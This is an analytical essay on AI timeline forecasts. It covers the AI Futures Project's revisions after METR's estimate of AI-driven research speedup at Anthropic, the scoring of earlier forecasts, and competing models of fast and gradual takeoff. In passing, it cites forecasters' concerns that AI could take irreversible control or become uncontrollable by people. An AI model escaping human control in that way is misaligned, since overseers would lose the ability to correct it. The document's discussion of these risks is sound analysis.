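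By August, Lifland and colleagues wanted to depend less on time horizons, so they added two other ways of estimating the date of the AC. They prefer the one that uses coding uplift. They subtract 1 from the uplift, since an uplift of 1 means no help, and assume that the remainder doubles at regular intervals.

With Kokotajlo's estimates of 2 for current coding uplift and 20 for an AC, uplift minus 1 had to grow from 1 to 19. He thought this quantity doubled every five months, so it would need a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Lifland and colleagues calculated a date of May 2028 from these estimates.

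The starting uplift of 2 was very uncertain. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees had reported an average of 4. With the other numbers unchanged, the AC would arrive in May 2029 if the starting uplift were 1.2, and in September 2027 if it were 4. The full model gives earlier dates than this simple calculation because its doublings speed up as the AC approaches.

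The other new method used revenue. The leading company's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined score from many benchmarks, and models were gaining about 15 points a year. The authors expected revenue to grow more slowly from then on, and they had to guess what revenue would correspond to an AC.

Kokotajlo got almost the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the parameters for all three estimates. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing.

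Kokotajlo also checked his dates against the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had raised their estimate of actual progress from 65 to about 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, which would put the AC in mid-2027. At 60 per cent, it would come in early 2028.

Two other changes in August make the dates harder to compare with earlier ones. The August forecasts assumed that development would go as fast as technically feasible, whereas earlier forecasts left it unclear whether they allowed for deliberate slowdowns. The August forecasts also included the time it takes to train a new model after finding a better algorithm, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

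### The November surprise

METR's assessment of Anthropic came less than three months later and included a guess that AI was responsible for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues based their figure of a 1.7-fold speedup from AI on that guess. Even Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the three authors', gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speedup that large by November.

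The model had predicted a much smaller speedup because waiting for experiments, and the share of progress that comes from computing power, limit how much AI's help with research can speed up progress. A speedup of 1.7 therefore requires a much larger gain in employees' productivity, or AI with much better research taste, than the authors had assumed. When they kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, AI typically reached the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. With Kokotajlo's December settings, that had happened in May 2030.

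METR's estimate of the total acceleration is imprecise, and METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. If the total were 1.3, AI's contribution would be lower still, and the model's forecast would have been much less wrong.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of SAR in several ways. One way used a simple model by Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model included AI speeding up its own development.

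| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on whether the parameters are allowed to vary |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | December 2027, or July 2027 if all the speedup came in the past year |
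| Davidson's simple model, assuming a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these six pieces of evidence rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic has reported about itself, so they are not independent, and an error in either source would move several dates together. Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, which would make the mid-2028 date too early. But several of the simpler methods leave out any further speedup from automation, and including it would make their dates earlier.

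The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. Lifland and colleagues got it by discarding the simulations that failed to match the new evidence, which left only unusual ones in which AI's research taste is already high and improving fast. If the model is wrong about how labour uplift turns into faster progress, these simulations may match the speedup for the wrong reasons. The date moves later if the simulations must match a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, because most of those that reach 1.7 by November are growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

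Their final forecast is that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development, with a 35 to 65 per cent chance of TED-AI before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given SAR a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. In January, Lifland's median forecast for TED-AI had been 2035.

### Out by years and back within twelve months

The first change, to later dates, attracted press attention in January 2026. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and that superintelligence was now forecast for 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), a reply to similar articles, objected that journalists had compared the earlier forecast's most likely year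 with the new forecasts' medians. Some had also attributed Lifland's results to Kokotajlo, because the project's website displayed Lifland's settings by default.

Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI, which the project equates with TED-AI, had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. These delays are substantial but smaller than the headlines suggested. When the scenario came out, Alexander told readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* to think of it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

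The move back has drawn the opposite criticism. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the blogger Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that people are changing their forecasts too quickly. METR did not rule out that Anthropic had also increased its experiment compute faster than usual, in which case AI would deserve less of the credit. He also objects to the TED-AI forecast. The AI Futures Model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as one more research problem, but critics think it depends on collecting data from outside AI research, and METR's report does not cover that.

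Mowshowitz thinks much of the change was overdue. In his view, people who changed their minds because of METR should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast their internal work was moving. If he is right, part of November's jump came from earlier information that the forecasters had underweighted, rather than from AI progress that month.

The authors defend the changes by saying they were always very uncertain and had said they would move their dates in both directions. In December, Kokotajlo also listed what would persuade him to expect an earlier date, including benchmark trends continuing at the same pace and AI revenue at least quadrupling in 2026. In April he moved his forecast earlier, as he had said he would, because progress had been faster than he expected.

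The November date is harder to defend on those grounds. A SAR must also be an AC, so a SAR in 2027 means an AC by the end of that year. In December 2025, Lifland gave that little more than a 10 per cent chance. He now thinks it is more likely than not, and the largest single reason is an estimate from one company that outsiders cannot check. The new date falls just inside the 80 per cent range he gave in December.

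Both moves also depend largely on how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The December model's lower estimate of this speedup accounted for about two of the five years of delay, and METR's report suggests that the estimate was far too low. Fixing the programming error and including diminishing returns was right, whatever happened afterwards. But if METR's estimate holds, the corrected model predicted 2026 less accurately than the faulty one.

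The evidence from November is stronger for an early SAR than for a fast takeoff after it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, shifts strongly towards earlier automation of AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. A large speedup today suggests that full automation is closer. Whether progress then accelerates with a fixed supply of chips depends on how much further research effort AI adds as it improves, and how much harder the research becomes. These two rates determine b in the AI Futures Model, and METR's report measures neither directly.

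## Dates from laboratories and other forecasters, and how earlier forecasts scored

In October 2025, about a year before the AI Futures Project moved its own forecast back to 2027, OpenAI set public dates for automating AI research. On a livestream, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that AI would be able to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took the second prediction to mean AI that does entire research projects by itself. These dates are targets as well as forecasts, since OpenAI can put money and computing power into meeting them, and it also decides what counts as meeting them.

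### Whether OpenAI has its research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first target "according to our measurements". It uses "intern" to mean AI that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for a combined 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends all day on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends the day finding an important bug.

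The agents' success rates, which are more informative, generally rose between January and July, according to an AI classifier OpenAI used to grade their work. Still, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. People also set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

None of this refutes OpenAI's claim, because human interns need help too. But the definition includes no success rate and no limit on human help, so it is hard to see what result would have missed the target. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic asked 18 of its researchers a harder question, whether its Claude Mythos Preview model could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Only one thought it already could, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Four others gave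 it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around the model.

OpenAI's description of the 2028 system now sounds more modest than Harvey's. The company says it wants an automated researcher that can work under human supervision. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would make human researchers unnecessary, so OpenAI could meet its March 2028 target without having one. The AI Futures Project expects an SAR before then.

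### What other forecasters expect

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues noted that some leaders of the top laboratories expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people, within one to four years. Anthropic, at the early end, told the White House in March 2025 to expect AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, a period that has now begun. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that there was a 50% chance of AI with all of a human's cognitive abilities by the end of the decade.

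Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By superintelligence he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is the TED-AI stage. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says AI's success in mathematics changed his mind. He argues that tireless trial and error is worth more in AI development than in mathematics, because mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, while an AI laboratory mainly wants to know which training recipe works best.

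Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, means something stronger. He told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling the systems he had in mind. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), expects full automation much later, but thinks that in 2027 AI will beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

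*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates a trend in AI's success at ordinary office tasks. It uses more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, who judged AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks derived from a US government catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. The paper's projection for 2030 concerns minimally sufficient work on tasks a language model can attempt, which is well short of automating whole jobs.

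| Stage | Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of AI research | OpenAI, October 2025 | Intern that does well-defined tasks under direction | September 2026, which OpenAI says it met |
| AI research | OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated researcher, under human supervision | March 2028 |
| AI research | Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
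| AI research | Mowshowitz, November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat below 50 per cent in 2027 |
| Office tasks | Mertens and colleagues, July 2026 | Minimally sufficient work on most text-based tasks | 88 to 97 per cent success by 2030 |
| Nearly all cognitive work | Anthropic, March 2025 | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Nearly all cognitive work | Demis Hassabis, January 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | 50 per cent by the end of the decade |
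| Nearly all cognitive work | Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly 2027 |
| Nearly all cognitive work | Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | About 20 per cent before 2029 |
| Superintelligence | Paul Christiano, November 2026 | AI much better than people at almost everything | About one in three within a year, if nobody slows down |
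| Whole economy | Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Some of these forecasts are fairly close. If Christiano gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance within a year, he presumably gives automated AI research at least that chance, which fits Mowshowitz's figure for 2027. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had slowed down and nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. Erdil and Kokotajlo are further apart, since Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent. But they agree that even Erdil's 20 per cent is high enough to require a plan.

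The November forecasts are not independent of one another. They came out days or weeks after METR's report on Anthropic, which Patel cites as evidence. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write his essay.

### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Surveys of AI researchers have produced much later dates, and small changes in wording can move the answers by decades. In October 2023 AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for full automation of every occupation. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post about the results on the forum LessWrong, different respondents answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the answers.

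The medians a year earlier had been 2060 and 2164. Sarma and colleagues add that asking about the same milestone in different ways can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. The first median moved by about as much between the two surveys, from 2060 to 2047, so 2047 is a poor guide to what AI researchers thought even then.

In a newer survey, from December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. The researchers may have been less wrong about other fields, because a computer can check a proof much more easily than it can check most other work.

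Forecasting platforms have moved further than the surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts for AGI went from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, even for definitions that include robotics. In early 2026, before METR's report, prediction markets and models based on computing power still had central estimates in the 2030s.

### The grade for AI 2027

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the predictions for 2025 in their scenario, *AI 2027*, with what had happened. For each numerical prediction they estimated a pace of progress, where 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had valuations reaching $500 billion in June, and OpenAI's was $500 billion as of October. Taking six months instead of two is a pace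 of about a third.

OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the best score rose from 72 per cent to 74.5 per cent by mid-2025, short of the predicted 85. METR's time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of the 2025 model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the project's published curve, which contained an error.

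Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65 per cent, after averaging by category. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, though they considered this a worse measure. In July 2026, after five months of new data, they raised their estimate to about 75 per cent. Using the mean of the individual predictions would have raised the original estimate by about as much. They also judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, including that AI personal assistants would struggle to attract users, but they were grading their own descriptions.

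At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected slower growth in computing power and staff. The calculation is reasonable for the scenario's next year or so. It is much weaker for the takeoff itself, when AI is supposed to do most of the research, because the pace was measured when people still did nearly all of it.

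### How other forecasters did

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, but most forecasters predicted too little. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Some of the forecasts came from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd had joined in August 2025. His own forecasts for the first two measures below were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by more than he did.

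| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32 per cent by the end of 2026 | 40 per cent by the end of 2025, 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | Todd: 23 per cent by the end of 2026 | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80 per cent success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
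| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4 per cent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 per cent |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

These are fewer separate tests than they appear. Todd explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Many of his own forecasts were about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend held, so his forecasts were too slow on several measures. Anyone who had guessed that it would hold would now look like an excellent forecaster.

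Some forecasts were accurate. The research group Epoch AI, in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, compared the median answers to another survey with results at the end of 2025. Respondents expected the best model to score 40 per cent on FrontierMath, and it scored 40.7. They were also about right on RE-Bench, METR's research engineering problems, but underestimated scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points. They overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified.

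Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, according to Todd. Things they said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen. Forecasts look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website. By August 2026 it had settled five prominent forecasts and marked four as misses, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025. The two results are compatible, because the website marks a forecast as wrong even if it comes true six months late, which Todd would count as nearly right. The website also deliberately picks the most prominent predictions, and five is a tiny sample.

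Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. In *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert recalls that the main AI risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on the forecast timelines. That forecasters underestimated benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence that they have also underestimated how soon AI will change offices and factories.

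The record is even less informative about automated research, office work and physical industry, because those stages have not arrived. Until one of them does, the only forecasts of its date that can be scored are those that were too early. Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 has already failed, for example, while a forecast for 2047 cannot be judged yet. The next forecast in the table to come due is Anthropic's, which puts AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners in early 2027.

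## The view that research and the wider economy are automated together over several years

The AI Futures Project expects AI to transform AI research first, mostly out of public view, and the economy afterwards. Another group of forecasters expects both to change together. They think AI progress needs chips, money and data, and that only an economy already using a lot of AI can supply enough of them. Most of them still expect economic growth many times faster than today's, and their models project full automation in the 2030s or 2040s.

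### Christiano's slow takeoff

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI would still be enormously valuable, and companies would put it to work. It might raise world economic growth to 50 per cent a year before anyone had an AI that could raise it to 100 per cent. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive after weaker ones had already transformed the world.

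Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, more than five times today's rate. The word "slow" is confusing because AI changes the world sooner in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. Kokotajlo has long objected to measuring takeoff by output, arguing that AI could take irreversible control before growth accelerates.

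Even then, Christiano was not certain of a slow takeoff. He debated the question at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expected an abrupt jump. Scott Alexander's account of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, puts Christiano's chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. In November 2026 Christiano gave the same odds for superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. World output shows no sign of a four-year doubling, so superintelligence that soon would be very different from what he thought most likely in 2018.

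Christiano's explanation has also moved closer to the fast view. His main short-term worry is now that AI development is increasingly automated, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of labour going into it. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks that mostly the dates have changed, and that Christiano might have described much the same dangers in 2016. The interview also discussed why AI revenue growth was slowing when METR had just estimated that progress had doubled. This is puzzling on the 2018 view, because better AI should be earning more money well before it becomes superintelligent.

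### Davidson's compute-centred model

In 2023, Tom Davidson turned the idea of a gradual takeoff into a model that forecasts dates, in a draft report for Open Philanthropy. He explains its main lessons in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. The model ranks the economy's cognitive tasks by how much effective compute it takes to automate them. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of these tasks. Davidson measures takeoff from when AI can do 20 per cent of them, weighted by their economic value, to when it can do them all.

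His two most important guesses are that training an AI to do every task would take about 10^36 arithmetic operations with the algorithms of the early 2020s, and that training one to do 20 per cent of tasks would take about ten thousand times fewer. A wider gap between these two amounts means a longer takeoff.

AI also helps to close the gap. When it can do a fifth of cognitive tasks, it can do some of the work of designing chips and improving algorithms, so hardware and software improve faster. It also increases output elsewhere, and investors expecting further profits pay for more chips and larger training runs. The resulting increase in effective compute lets AI automate more tasks. With Davidson's central settings, AI can do all cognitive tasks by about 2040, roughly three years after it can do 20 per cent of them, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

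Epoch AI wrote the code for the model and ran its simulations. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where people can enter their own settings, and the forecast date is sensitive to those settings. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used for AI experiments and the efficiency of algorithms are each growing about three- to fourfold a year. If training compute grows at a similar rate, effective compute grows nine- to sixteenfold a year. GPT-4, trained in 2022, used about 2 × 10^25 operations, so Davidson's target is 50 billion times higher. At that rate, effective compute would reach the target between 2031 and 2034 without any help from AI, and would cross the ten-thousandfold gap in about three to four years. With AI's help, both would happen sooner.

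The number of operations needed for full automation is much less certain than the growth rates. If it were 10^31 instead of 10^36, the same extrapolation would reach it in 2027 or 2028. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between these numbers, because nobody has yet trained an AI that can do every task.

If hardware and algorithms contribute equally, reaching 10^36 takes a training run with more than 200,000 times the computation of GPT-4's. The wider economy matters because AI would probably have to earn a great deal from ordinary businesses before anyone could pay for the chips. On the fast view, laboratories can avoid much of this expense because automated researchers will find better algorithms for the chips they already have. Davidson's model includes that possibility as one part of a larger loop, and he later studied the software part on its own.

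### GATE, a model of the whole economy

*GATE* (2025) presents Epoch AI's attempt to model AI development and the economy together. The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, as it is called in full, is based on the general form of the integrated assessment models that economists use to study climate change, and it has three modules.

The AI development module turns spending on chips and research into effective compute. Some of this compute trains better models, and the rest runs them as workers. The automation module is similar to Davidson's ordering of tasks. More training compute increases the share of tasks AI can do, while the compute for running models determines how much of that work it actually does. In the economic module, people and AI produce output, and households consume some of it and invest the rest. Research raises productivity, but ideas get harder to find, so growth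 can continue only if research inputs keep growing, and automation can supply those inputs.

GATE calculates investment from its expected returns, whereas a simpler forecast might extend current spending. If automating another tenth of all tasks would be very profitable, investors in the model start buying chips years in advance. They can't expand instantly, because the model makes very rapid investment more expensive. This roughly represents the fact that a country can't double its chip factories in a month, even if it has the money.

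With median settings, AI automates all tasks in about 2034. Before then, economic growth can reach about 30 per cent a year, enough to double output in a little over two and a half years. Growth accelerates before full automation because AI can add a lot of labour to the economy without doing every task. Growth slows if the remaining human tasks are essential and hard to replace.

Epoch AI says GATE is meant for the period leading up to full automation, and that its predictions will probably be poor near that point and afterwards. In the model, training compute is useful mainly because it automates more tasks. Once AI can do them all, there is no reason to train another AI, so training falls to zero. Real companies might keep training to build AI that does things no person can. GATE is therefore of little use for forecasting the step from AI that can do every human job to superintelligence.

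Its investors also foresee how automation will unfold and spend accordingly, but real investors might doubt the forecasts until revenue arrives. If they do, and all the other settings are right, the 2034 date is too early. The date would be too late if better algorithms alone drove an acceleration.

### The argument for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett give the fullest version of the argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that AI will earn more, and contribute more to growth, by doing ordinary work than by doing research and development (R&D). The second is that AI will automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it can replace researchers. Only the second claim directly contradicts the fast view.

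US output per hour grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.4 percentage points of this to R&D, half of it private and half public. Around half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job. The United States spends about twenty times as much on other labour as on research labour. They estimate that a 1 per cent increase in labour across the economy raises output by about 0.6 per cent, roughly five times as much as a 1 per cent increase in R&D does.

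But increasing all labour by 1 per cent takes about twenty times as many AI workers as increasing research labour by 1 per cent. Suppose a country has one unit of research labour and twenty of other labour, and AI adds 99 units. If they all do other work, other labour rises only sixfold, which multiplies output by 2.9 at Erdil and Barnett's rate. If they all do research, research labour rises a hundredfold, which multiplies output by 1.7 at their preferred estimate for R&D, or by 4 at a higher estimate that they derive from other economists' work. Extending these rates so far is very rough, but it shows that which use of AI raises output more depends on the estimate for R&D, and economists disagree about that estimate.

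People who forecast a fast takeoff can also accept that R&D has contributed little to growth, because their argument is about AI research, a small part of R&D that matters because it improves AI itself. Erdil and Barnett add that companies capture only part of the value of their research, so they have less reason to use AI for it. This argument is weaker for an AI laboratory, which can use a better algorithm in its own next model and keep it secret.

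The argument therefore depends heavily on whether automating AI research would greatly accelerate AI progress. Erdil and Barnett doubt that it would, because researchers need experiments as well as ideas. If researchers' effort were the only input, they would put the chance of a self-sustaining software acceleration at about 50%. They think the actual chance is much lower because algorithmic efficiency has grown at a similar rate to experiment compute, which suggests that experiments matter too.

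They compare this with American manufacturing, where economists estimate that the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines is 0.7. When the elasticity is below 1, a shortage of one input eventually limits production, however much there is of the other. If researchers and experiments were equally important at the start and had an elasticity of 0.7, unlimited researchers alone would make research only about five times faster. A laboratory would then have to wait for more chips, and AI could speed up chip production only by working throughout the supply chain.

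Kokotajlo and other fast forecasters reply that automated researchers with better taste would learn more from each experiment. Erdil and Barnett also acknowledge that the manufacturing figure is weak evidence about AI research. Another reason for their doubt was that decades of better programming tools, and more recently language models, had not dramatically accelerated science. METR's estimate that AI caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress weakens this point, at least for AI research, but does not show how large the acceleration could become before a shortage of experiments limits it.

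### Which jobs go first

Erdil and Barnett base their argument about timing on the tasks that researchers do. They listed 14 tasks of medical scientists from a US government survey of occupations, and judged that AI could do only six of them using language, logic and mathematics alone, including only one of the five most important. The top-ranked task is handling toxic materials safely. They also had GPT-4.5 classify the tasks in 12 research occupations, and it classified much of the work as requiring either physical presence or complicated use of a computer. They argue that an AI able to do all of this work would already be able to do many jobs that are more routine.

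This is a strong objection to the idea that AI will automate science in general and then everything else. It is less convincing for AI research, which involves no toxic materials and already happens on computers. But it still partly applies, because AI researchers also coordinate with colleagues and manage long projects. AI might take over AI research years before it can replace medical scientists.

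Evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI has automated much more of coding than of selling houses or running a shop, which are among the jobs Erdil and Barnett expected it to take over before research. They also expected several disruptive waves of job losses before AI transformed science or the economy, but so far AI has had no large effect on employment. The order of automation looks closer to what the fast view predicts, although AI has not fully automated research either.

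Mertens and colleagues found that AI was improving across many office tasks at once. They call this a "rising tide", as opposed to a "crashing wave", in which AI suddenly masters a narrow group of tasks. This fits Erdil and Barnett's expectation that AI will gradually take on more kinds of work. But the study covered ordinary occupations, so it doesn't rule out a sudden advance inside an AI laboratory.

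### Data from the real world

Another reason to expect research and the economy to be automated together is that AI may need data from the jobs it is meant to do. A company can test a program on its own computers, but it may need thousands of real negotiations to learn what makes a good negotiator. The writer Tom Reed argues that the data for superintelligence in most fields other than coding will come only from using AI throughout the economy.

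ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, modifies the AI Futures Model to explore a related problem. The post divides research taste into two skills. One is predicting whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large one, which a laboratory can check. The other is judging whether a better test score means a more useful model, which is much harder to check without real users. In the AI Futures Model, research taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Here the harder skill improves by only half a standard deviation.

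That change moves TED-AI from June 2027 to February 2029, a substantial delay but far short of decades. The slower rate is also an assumption. Much of the delay would disappear if AI learned to judge usefulness from companies' existing records.

Kokotajlo told Patel that he expects AI's need for so much data to be a temporary problem. He thinks that once AI does all AI research, it will soon find ways to learn quickly from many kinds of experience. In a separate interview with Patel, Christiano explained how an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could still be better than people at dealing with the outside world. No one has directly tested either answer, because AI has not yet done what Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to do.

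### What the public would see

If Erdil and Barnett are right, most people will know that AI is transforming the economy long before it can replace all researchers. By then, many workers will have lost their jobs, and voters will have had time to demand a response. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the public finds out late. Erdil and Barnett warn against assuming that public opinion will stay as it is until AI becomes extremely powerful.

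They also expect laboratories to earn more from AI that can use ordinary office software than from AI scientists. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, started Mechanize with another former Epoch researcher in April 2025, aiming to automate all work. By August 2026, however, the company was training AI agents to write software, and its most valuable customers were AI laboratories that wanted better coders. Google was in talks to hire some of its staff in a deal worth over $1.5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*.

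### Whether the dates have changed

In 2025 Erdil and Besiroglu expected full automation in 2045 or later, according to the description of their podcast interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They thought an intelligence explosion was implausible, but expected the economy eventually to double every year or two. Their date was at least a decade later than GATE's date with median settings. Both men had worked on AI forecasts at Epoch, but they evidently did not treat the model's output as their own forecast.

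Barnett shared Erdil's view of broad automation but expected the transformation in ten to fifteen years, when Erdil was saying thirty or more. Someone could therefore believe that AI will spread through research and offices together and still expect this by the mid-2030s.

Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, has since moved his median to 2040, though he may not mean exactly the same milestone as in 2025. His view of the intelligence explosion has changed more. He told Patel there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance that a software-only singularity would occur within three years, with AI improving its own algorithms by many orders of magnitude on a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data. This might compress ten years of progress into six months. Erdil still thinks the evidence is too weak to make such a singularity likely, and he says this is his main disagreement with both Kokotajlo and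 Christiano.

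## The view that automation takes decades

Many economists would consider Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation early. So would Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, who expect the economy to take decades to absorb AI however fast the technology improves. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* came out in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*, and the two are often read as opposites.

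Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the Industrial Revolution, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. They also don't expect AI to stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that a disappointing new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, because they predict slow effects even from rapidly improving AI.

### From a better model to a changed workplace

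Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from AI research to economic change into four stages, each with its own speed. Researchers improve the models, companies build products from them, people learn to use the products, and organisations, laws and industries change in response. In software, the third stage involved programmers moving from casual experiments to more careful ways of working with coding agents. In the fourth, companies might write their own software instead of buying it. Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July conference keynote, that this last stage takes decades and had hardly begun, even in software.

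Better models directly speed up only part of a software engineer's job. Narayanan divides the job into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for its faults. Coding was perhaps a third of the work. If agents did that third instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would finish projects only 1.5 times as fast.

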